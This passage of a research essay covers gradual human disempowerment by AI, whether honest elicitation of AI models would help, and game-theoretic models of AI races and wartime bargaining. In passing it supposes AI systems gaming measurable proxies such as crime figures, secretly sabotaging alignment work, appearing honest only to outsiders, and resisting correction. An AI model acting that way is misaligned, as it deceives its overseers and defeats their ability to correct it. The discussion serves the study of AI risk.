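The idea of a slow loss of control is older than the term "gradual disempowerment". Part one of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow-rolling catastrophe that starts because machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure". The essay argues that an AI catastrophe probably won't consist of a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

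A police chief can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report. A human chief who tries the second will soon run out of ideas, or journalists will notice. An AI system that tests thousands of policies against the crime figures will find the policies that lower them most, whether or not they prevent crime. When similar systems run companies, schools and courts, the figures all look good, and people gradually lose the ability to tell whether things are going well or to change them.

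Honest elicitation would prevent much of this story, because the story depends heavily on ignorance. Someone could ask a model how many people were actually robbed last year, and developers could train systems on the answer instead of the official figures. It isn't surprising that honest elicitation would help, since it is a partial solution to alignment and Christiano was describing what happens if alignment fails.

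Competition plays a larger part in the "production web", a story that Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy AI assistants for their managers, then find that the assistants can manage the staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade increasingly with one another, until a group of them in materials, construction and utilities can operate with no outside input. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Everyone enjoys cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies have harmed anybody.

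By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but the story ends the same way. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and strict countries either relax their rules or lose importance. He calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up. On this view, making one company's AI safe would not change the outcome by itself, just as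 distracting one walker would not stop the group. Critch still wants safer individual systems, but he thinks people also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

### Would an honest adviser warn the board?

In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano asked why the companies would stop serving their shareholders if each company's AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned chief executive, human or not, would presumably explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories.

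Critch replied that by then the board would have told its AI to stop asking. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first holds regular meetings to check what the board wants, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board ends them. The AI might well warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement.

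Christiano argued that a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people would cost very little. If the average owner reinvests 99% of income, and a more humane owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people, he estimated that the humane owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate. In that case, the humane owner keeps 10,000^(95/99 − 1), or about 69%, of the original share.

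Critch instead saw the difficulty as getting rival groups to agree. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency grows up within one of them. Its advantage is always too small to alarm a regulator, but over time the other culture is forced to copy the subculture. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete equally shrewd investors who want human flourishing. He also asked for a concrete example of how American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than America and China do, but he and Critch didn't reach agreement.

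Another participant argued that governments would step in. A handful of states already have the power to regulate companies and coerce smaller countries, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers at least did not lie about an approaching extinction, leaders would learn that they too were going to die and would have a strong reason to bargain.

This objection seems strong if the outcome is that everyone dies, because people will give up a great deal to stay alive. It is weaker if people live comfortably but have no influence. And in Critch's account, the AI may tell the truth without changing the outcome, so greater honesty wouldn't save those companies. They would need acting on the warning to require little sacrifice, as Christiano expects, or some way for rival boards to make binding agreements with one another.

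### What owners and voters would keep

Davidson makes the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues. He says people may stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies, data centres and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners, whose own AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments can tax whatever is left. He also expects owners' spending to influence what culture AI produces. People visibly harmed by addictive content will lose status, he argues, so others will copy those who are doing well.

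On politics, Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could lose power if alignment works. They would have truthful, extremely capable assistants to warn them of impending disaster, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He thinks scenarios in which alignment works and everyone still loses power are coherent, but much less likely than either of those outcomes.

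Kulveit replied in the comments that the paper uses "aligned" to mean, roughly, that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. If the word instead meant that AI carries out humanity's considered wishes, the problem would disappear by definition.

Kulveit also doubted that legal ownership would protect people for long, since property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. A commenter writing on his behalf added that someone who loses their savings today can go out and work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve, and automation would put nearly everybody in the pensioner's position. Kulveit's own example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name even though the king has almost no say in how the government spends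 it. He also thought Davidson's view of culture had the causes the wrong way round, because culture largely determines what consumers want.

Kulveit replies that the outcome for the state depends on whom its AI systems obey. If they serve the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the first problem and change the systems' goals, and why systems that served the state wouldn't protect its people, which is one of the state's formal purposes. Kulveit's examples don't fully answer these good questions, but he has found a gap in the optimistic case, because "aligned AI in government" could describe several very different countries, depending on whom the AI obeys.

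Kings are a favourite example on this side of the argument. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads, and why English aristocrats, who could see industry coming, ended up with little of the new wealth. A critic in the comments objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought his parliament and was executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered him. If so, the history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual decline. It also suggests that lack of information wasn't the main problem, since Charles knew what Parliament wanted.

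Even if Davidson is right about presidents and chief executives, most people could still end up as powerless as Kulveit and colleagues fear. He accepts that automation could severely concentrate wealth and power without anyone plotting to seize them. Any estimate of the remaining risk should count that outcome only once, either as disempowerment or as concentrated power.

### Failures of information and failures of incentive

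Whether truthful answers would help depends on why people let something happen. They may not know about it or may have misunderstood it, which is a failure of information. In a failure of incentive, everyone knows about it, but nobody gains by stopping alone.

Suppose 100 companies each gain $2 million by taking people out of their important decisions. Each company that does so also causes $5 million of harm, spread evenly over the owners of all 100. The company's own share of the harm is only $50,000, so it comes out $1.95 million ahead. But when all 100 companies do the same, each gains $2 million and loses $5 million. In general, with n companies, a gain of g and a total harm of c for each company that automates, this trap exists whenever

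c/n < g < c.

If the owners wrongly believe that the harm is zero, they also have a failure of information, which an honest model can correct by telling them that c is $5 million. Each owner still profits from automating, because c/n is still smaller than g.

The outcome depends heavily on the number of companies. With two companies, each bears half of the harm it causes, or $2.5 million. That is more than the gain, so neither automates once it knows the facts. This supports Davidson's point that a few leaders with truthful advisers could avoid a catastrophe that would hurt them all. It also means that concentrated power, which is a danger in itself, makes this failure easier to avoid. But if the harm falls mainly on citizens who own no shares, rather than on the people who decide, even a single company with perfect information would automate.

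Honesty can still help with incentives indirectly, by making agreements easier to reach and enforce. The 100 companies would each be $3 million better off if they all kept people in charge. They are more likely to agree to this if they believe the same figures, and to stick to it if an inspector can ask each company's AI whether it still consults anyone. But rivals have to agree to be inspected. Davidson describes two countries whose AI systems can't verify each other because neither country will let the other's system examine its code and training data. Honest elicitation would make an inspection more reliable, but it wouldn't make either country agree to one.

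A state that gets its revenue from AI has a different incentive problem. Its citizens may all understand what is happening and want to stop it, but they no longer have anything the government needs. Unions and voters could use a forecast of this to bargain while the government still depends on taxing wages. If the forecast came twenty years later, they would mostly learn from it what they had already lost.

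Honesty may also bring the later date closer. Managers and ministers would probably hand over more decisions, and sooner, if they could check whether an AI system was hiding something, just as coup plotters would if they could check whether it would obey them. Davidson regards much of this as good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could make better decisions for them. He may be right, but guaranteeing honest answers doesn't guarantee that the decisions will serve the people affected.

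### When nobody wants the truth

Davidson then builds the best case he can against his own view. In it, developers know how to make truthful AI but choose not to sell it. Truthful systems make their makers look bad, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Governments like hearing that their reasons for racing ahead are noble. Eventually the companies deceive even themselves about what they are selling, so their owners have no truthful adviser either, and nobody hears a warning.

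Some people in this story still use honest AI. The majority take its warnings as attacks and ignore careful studies showing that their own systems are less reliable. More and more of them come to believe that AI systems deserve their own resources, even when the systems do nothing valuable with those resources. The minority who use honest AI can invest wisely and keep their share of wealth, but that share may be under 1%, and the majority can outvote them on any issue.

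Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts that it is a large risk, because AI has to be truthful where customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could always keep a truthful model for its own use. This last reason is probably the strongest, because a company gains nothing by misleading its own planners, even if it gains by flattering its customers.

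This failure of information would remain after a technical solution, because people don't ask for the truth even though it is available. The three meanings of "solved" also differ most clearly here. If a method merely exists, Davidson's story can still happen. If every leading developer uses it, the story becomes much less likely, although customers could still avoid asking questions whose answers they would dislike.

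Another proposal is to give every citizen an AI that represents their interests. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one commenter pictures an AI that works as part of its user, like a prosthetic leg, rather than carrying the user like a passenger. Another notes that Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would be enough, but is unsure whether that is because they doubt everyone would get one. That doubt seems reasonable, because in the worked example the government would have to pay for these assistants after it had stopped needing its citizens.

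### Is "are people losing control?" a clear question?

Many useful questions about people's influence are clear enough for narrow elicitation. For example, an honest model could tell a member of parliament what share of revenue comes from wages, or how many benefit decisions a human official changed last year.

"Are people losing control?" is a much harder question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way of ever regaining it. People might still be numerous and prosperous. The paper places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but it acknowledges that the score depends on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also leaves open how influence is spread among people. Two honest models with identical facts could therefore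 give different scores.

A single person's loss of control is easier to define. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models somebody who takes advice from an AI, which it calls an oracle, and measures disempowerment at time t as

Dis_t = V_alone − E[V_t].

V_alone is what the person could have achieved at the start without the AI, judged by the goals they had then. E[V_t] is the expected value, by those same goals, of how things go for the person from time t on. If V_alone is greater than E[V_t], the person has lost something they could originally have secured. In the main mechanism, the person's goals stay the same, but their power to pursue them without the AI declines as the relationship develops. The paper leaves to future work the case in which the relationship changes the person's goals. That case matters most for the argument about culture, where it is unclear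 whether to judge outcomes by the old goals or the new ones.

ARC would leave such hard questions to people's wiser future selves. This is a sensible plan for many problems, but it assumes that they will still have the power to decide and will have formed their views in a way people today would accept. Gradual disempowerment threatens both assumptions. If a generation grows up on culture made by AI and is happy to let AI systems run everything, asking them whether something went wrong won't help much, and an honest model might correctly predict today that they will be content.

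People could deal with part of this by agreeing on narrower questions in advance. A parliament might decide now that it always wants to be able to replace the tax office's AI systems within a month, and ask every year whether it still could. That question is hypothetical, but it is no vaguer than the questions engineers ask about a bridge. The hard part is choosing which abilities to protect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research that Kulveit and colleagues want, which includes distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened. Honest models could supply much better data for this work, but somebody would still have to decide how little influence is too little.

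### Slow or sudden

Critics also say the argument doesn't specify its mechanism. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says that, even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Attempts to diagram the argument show how much is missing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a path from generally capable AI to displaced workers to people who can't afford to survive. Davidson's objection applies to the last step, which happens only if displaced workers own nothing and nobody taxes the owners on their behalf.

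If the process is gradual, people may have time to work out the details. Davidson argues that researchers can safely leave much of the problem until later, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He also doubts that slightly misaligned AI would stay misaligned for the years the process would take, because millions of AI systems could spend those years improving alignment, unless they were secretly sabotaging the work. Honest answers would strengthen this argument considerably, since people could ask the systems about sabotage. They would help less if AI obeys its owners and competition causes the harm.

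But the process may not stay gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) is an economic model of how firms combine human and machine workers as AI improves. Whether people leave slowly or suddenly depends on the curvature of one function in the model. If the function is strictly concave, each firm reduces its human share continuously. If it is strictly convex, firms employ either only people or only machines, and a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms out of business at once. The model covers employment and industry structure but not voters or governments, so it can't show that people would lose political influence in the same way. It does weaken the case for waiting, because in the convex case a statistician who tracked the share of human staff in each firm would see no change until the human firms closed. An honest AI with good information about costs could predict the closures,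 but only if someone thought to ask about costs before the staffing figures changed.

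## Models of racing: when a developer would skip the method

Honest elicitation protects people only if developers use it, and a developer that fears losing to a rival may decide to skip it. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. Most of them treat safety as something a developer can trade for speed, without separating honest elicitation from other precautions. They still help show how little a method must slow developers down for competitors to adopt it voluntarily, and whether those competitors would act on what they learned.

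### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

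A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more as μ grows, so when μ is large, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

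s = μ/(ne), capped at 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team in a two-team race chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If e were 0.5, teams would choose full safety in a two-team race and s = 0.4 in a five-team race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. The promise would presumably lower e, because a team that receives part of the winner's profits loses less when another team wins.

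Every team in this race already judges the danger correctly, so a truthful report of it wouldn't change any team's choice. The teams take the risk because of their incentives, so honest elicitation can help only by making safety less of a competitive disadvantage.

### How information can add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger rises when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, stronger teams take more precautions than weaker ones, with each choosing s = x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses s = Δ/e, so it is less safe when its lead Δ over the runner-up is smaller. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster in both cases is two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five.

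A team that doesn't know its position in the race has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in. If a leader sees a rival just behind it, it knows that any precaution might make it lose. It can be careful when its lead is long, but long leads are uncommon. The average gap between the best two teams is a third of the full range of possible positions when there are two teams, and a sixth when there are five.

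When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In other cases, more information can increase the risk, which is a problem for honest elicitation because it might supply some of that information. A developer could ask its own model how capable it is, and a spy inside a rival company could ask the rival's model.

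### Adding an alignment tax

Armstrong and colleagues charge every team the same price for safety, since one unit of safety costs one unit of score. The following extension, which is not in their paper, lets the price vary. Let safety cost ts, where t is the alignment tax, so that a team's score is c − ts. Lowering s by ε now raises the chance of winning by tε/μ, and balancing gain against cost as before gives

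s = μ/(net), capped at 1.

Five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose a safety level of 1/(5t), which is 0.2 when t is 1 and 0.4 when t is 0.5. When t is 0.2 or less, they choose full safety even without a law or agreement requiring it.

That threshold assumes that the teams know nothing about one another's capabilities. Dividing every score by t leaves the ranking unchanged, so a tax of t has the same effect as replacing μ with μ/t, and the paper's other formulas carry over. They give these chances of disaster for five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1:

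| Alignment tax t | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.02% | 12% |

A tax of 0.05 means that full safety sets a team back by one-twentieth of the gap between the weakest and the strongest possible team. Even then, a leader that knows a rival is close will sometimes cut precautions. The risk disappears in every column only as the tax approaches zero.

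This is roughly why ARC asks for similar running time. Christiano and colleagues also want training to need only slightly more computation than usual. Their stated aim is to remove the economic incentives to take risky actions. They claim that a worst-case solution would make people significantly more likely to survive in worlds where "humanity's response is uncoordinated", and call this ARC's plan A.

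The extension supports ARC's claim if the tax is close to zero, since even hostile teams that can't agree on anything would then choose full safety. It also shows that "similar" running time may not be similar enough when the race is close. The tax, t, covers everything a team must do to be safe, and running the elicitation method is only part of that.

### The cost of asking and the cost of acting

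ARC's conditions limit what a developer gives up to have a model that can answer honestly, but not what the developer loses when the answer is bad news.

Acting on an unwelcome answer sometimes means giving up little. If the SmartVault's reporter reveals that a plan is bad, the search moves on to the next one, and the owner loses little if that plan is nearly as good as the first one looked. But suppose an honest model reports that a company's most profitable trading strategy works by deceiving its customers, or that the model itself would resist correction once it had enough access. The company may then have to give up the strategy, or retrain the model and delay its release for months.

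Under the extended formula, five teams that know nothing about one another's capabilities would all use a method with a tax of 0.05. If the answers reveal a problem and fixing it raises the total tax to 0.8, each team chooses s = 0.25, accepting a 75% chance of disaster even though they all asked the right questions.

Suppose a developer has a finished system, and honest answers reveal a 50% chance of disaster if it launches. If it holds back, a rival will certainly launch a system with a 20% chance of disaster. Using the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* with e set to 0.5, a rival's safe launch is worth half as much to the developer as its own. Launching is then worth 0.5 to the developer and holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it launches, even though holding back would have cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. This developer would hold back only if its own risk were above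 60%, so honest answers could reveal a serious risk without stopping it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar concern about governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, which is how powerful its systems are, and a safety range, which is how powerful a system it can handle safely. Through risk evaluation, the developer learns when the frontier is about to leave the safety range. It then needs capability restraint, the ability to stop or slow down, and without this the evaluation loses much of its value. Honest elicitation would be an excellent form of risk evaluation, but it would provide restraint only if the developer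 were free to wait.

Several developers might each be willing to stop if their models answered that the work was too dangerous, provided the others stopped too. Distrust makes this harder, because a developer that reports such an answer sounds much like one that has fallen behind and wants its rivals to slow down. It could let rivals question the model, but that might expose its research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing itself promotes secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. A developer that expects to go ahead regardless may also prefer not to ask its model, since a record of the answer could embarrass it later.

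### Races in which developers can respond

The effect of a truthful warning also depends on who bears the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster hits every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay more and move more slowly, but only developers that skip precautions bear the risk. A truthful warning should be more persuasive in that model, because a developer that ignores it bears all the harm itself.

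Even then, the immediate rewards can favour recklessness. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated game in which an unsafe choice earns 1.4 more per round than a safe one, whatever the other company does. The penalty comes only at the end, when a company that made many unsafe choices is more likely to lose everything it has earned. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing an idealised race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They resemble the weak teams that gamble in the 2013 model. People playing a game have much less at stake than an AI company, but if companies behave similarly, those that lag will be the most likely to skip the method.

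In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can strike only if at least one firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits permanently.

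A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β, and if both keep to the speed of safety research, they grow at g(α − β). When the hazard λ (the rate at which disasters strike) is the same however far the firms go past the limit, both do better by pacing together than by racing together if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

For pacing to last, each firm must also have no reason to break away from it. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At hazard levels in between, either can be an equilibrium.

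Their result on information runs against the 2013 one. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can use what it learns only to adjust its own precautions. In the later model, a firm can also use it to respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. The later model seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which make many decisions over several years. Honest elicitation would also be useful there, since an inspector could ask a firm's AI what the firm had built but not released.

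But a partial safety method could make racing more attractive. If α − β = 0.2 a year and g = 0.5, the two firms prefer pacing when the hazard is above 0.1 a year. At a hazard of 0.15 they prefer to pace, and they run no risk if they manage it. A new method that removes two-thirds of the hazard would leave 0.05, and both firms would then prefer to race, at a risk of about 5% a year. (These figures are invented, but the inequality follows from Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs.) If the method also speeds up safety research, raising g to 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.04 and the firms prefer pacing again. So the effect of honest elicitation depends on whether it mainly makes racing less dangerous or mainly speeds up safety research.

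In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. In the model, three companies decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, starting with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ending with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get from the first stage to the last in 18 months. A common rule, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. These figures are illustrative rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose the speed he had assumed.

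Gan's equations also give a rough estimate of how much a solution to honest elicitation might reduce the risk. In his model, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. If a solution did as much as three such years of research and arrived at the start, the 75% would fall to about 6%, provided the companies kept the same pace. That is nearly as good as the common rule. But a month of delay would then reduce risk by only about 1/22 as much as before, so the companies would have less reason to hold back.

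Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Audits don't slow the race in his model either, so he criticizes the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 for checking safety without limiting speed. Companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

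Uneven adoption creates a further problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" among players who disagree about the risk, and its preliminary analysis suggests that unequal investment in safety research could also produce the trap. A company that had honest elicitation while its rivals did not could reasonably think the world would be safer if it finished first, so the most careful company would have a defensible reason to hurry.

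### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

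They then lower the figure for both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk of nuclear war, which would hurt the winner too. They lower the figure for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate other countries, and those countries can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the figure for both holding back from 3 to 5, because cooperation brings its own benefits and reduces other risks. The result is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by making the same choice as the other.

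Only the order of these figures is supposed to matter, but the argument depends heavily on the last revision. Before that revision, a country gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races, so racing never leaves it worse off than holding back. The case against racing therefore needs cooperation to be worth more than a solo victory. Someone who thinks winning would settle the world's future in their country's favour may not accept that.

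Solving honest elicitation would weaken this selfish case against racing. With the final figures, holding back has the higher expected payoff if 5p > 3p + (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival also holds back, so p must be above one-third. If honest elicitation made racing safer and moved its payoffs back to 4 and 2, p would have to be above two-thirds. The payoffs probably wouldn't move all the way back, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks and think that technical alignment removes only misaligned takeover. Misuse, preventive war, the gradual transfer of power to AI and a breakdown of society from repeated disruption would still count against racing.

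Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that the rival may race anyway. In that case, most of the danger exists whatever one's own country does, and restraint mainly determines who wins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) strongly oppose racing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they support this reply by estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

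Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by persuading it that restraint is hopeless. They also argued in 2025 that a true race had not begun, since governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. That evidence could soon be out of date. The argument about influencing the rival should remain relevant for longer, but it applies only while the rival is undecided and can see what the other side is doing.

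Much of the disagreement is therefore about verification. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to track AI chips, inspect how people use them and ban training runs above a set size. They accept that the political will doesn't yet exist, and they expect every party to fear that the others have secret projects. Honest elicitation could help inspectors once they were inside a laboratory, but it couldn't reveal a laboratory that nobody had found.

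Even a country determined to race has no reason to refuse a method that costs almost nothing to run. The dispute matters more once a model's answer reveals a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that American developers could then spend about six months fixing it before a Chinese company caught up. That would be enough time for a four-month repair, but a year-long repair would require either an agreement or a willingness to come second.

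## Models of conflict between AI systems that tell the truth

A country that expects to come second in an AI race could attack its rival before the rival finishes. Even if the AI systems on both sides were perfectly honest with the people who built them, the two countries could still fight a war that leaves both worse off. Much of the theory behind this worry predates it, because political scientists have long tried to explain why states go to war even when they understand the harm it will do them.

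### Why a deal should exist

War destroys things, so two sides that fight have less to share afterwards. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this makes war puzzling even when each side expects to gain from it. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed.

In his example, two players have to divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 beats fighting. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

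p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The width of this bargaining range is the two sides' combined cost of war, c_A + c_B. If AI weapons cut that cost from $20 to $2 a side, the range would shrink from $40 to $4. A deal would still be possible, but negotiators would have much less room for error.

Fearon's model leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. An honest AI adviser would do little to restrain them. For leaders who share in the harm, he gives three reasons why they might fail to reach a peaceful deal: they have private information and a motive to bluff, they can't trust each other's promises, or they can't divide the prize. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies these reasons to powerful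 AI systems that act for rival parties. It also covers people who bargain with the help of narrower AI tools.

### Bluffing, and who may question the model

If both players are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Sharing what they know should resolve the disagreement, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to make threats whether or not it intended to act on them.

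Suppose, with invented figures, that A demands part of the $100 and B must accept or fight, with even odds of winning. War costs A $5. It costs B either $10 or $30, and A thinks the two equally likely. B will accept a share of $40 in the first case and $20 in the second. A can safely demand $60, or it can demand $80 and risk a war that is worth $45 to it. Demanding $80 is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = $62.50 on average, so A does that, and half the time the two sides fight. B can't prevent this by announcing that war would cost it only $10, because it would say so even if the cost were $30.

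If A could question B's AI model and trust the answer, A would demand exactly as much as B was willing to give up, and there would be no war. A's average share would rise to $70, but B would still end up with $40 or $20. B therefore has no reason to let A ask unless A offers it part of the gain.

If only B's own developer can question the model, A is no better informed. B already knew how much it would lose in a war, and A has no more reason to believe B's report of the model's answers than to believe B's own claims. Methods that make a model honest towards its developer therefore don't automatically make it informative to a rival.

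Even with access, A would need to know that the model it questioned was the one B actually relied on, and that B had not fed it false information, since an honest model can still be wrong. A would also need evidence that B had applied the elicitation method properly. ARC posed the problem for a developer who wants the truth from its own model, but B might prefer a model that only appears honest to outsiders. In Clifton's toy example, two robots can read each other's programs before each presses a button, but neither can verify that the program it read controls the other robot. Clifton calls these gaps in verification "credibility gaps" and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, may help close them.

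When every side can prove its strength, sometimes they all do. The strongest side proves its strength because it gains from being believed. Silence then suggests weakness, so the next strongest has a reason to prove its strength too, and so on down to the weakest. Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that this can fail when the proof also exposes a vulnerability. Japan was in roughly this position before its 1904 war with Russia. Its chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had good intelligence about the Russian forces, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

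AI systems might be better than generals at disclosing only the private information that a bargain requires. Clifton suggests that two systems could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only that information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies a related arrangement, in which one side reveals its secrets only if the other has committed to an agreement. Peace is always a possible outcome in their framework, provided both sides can make such disclosures and commitments, so solving the problem of private information may also depend on commitments that each side can trust.

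A model that is honest with its own developer can still correct the developer's mistakes. Fearon suspected that leaders disagree about relative strength more often because war is hard to predict than because they hold different secrets. If secrets were the main cause, a rational leader would become less confident when an adversary refused to back down. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way about military strength. A truthful model could tell its own government that the government was overconfident, which would make war less likely even if the rival never asked the model anything.

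### A war in which nobody lies

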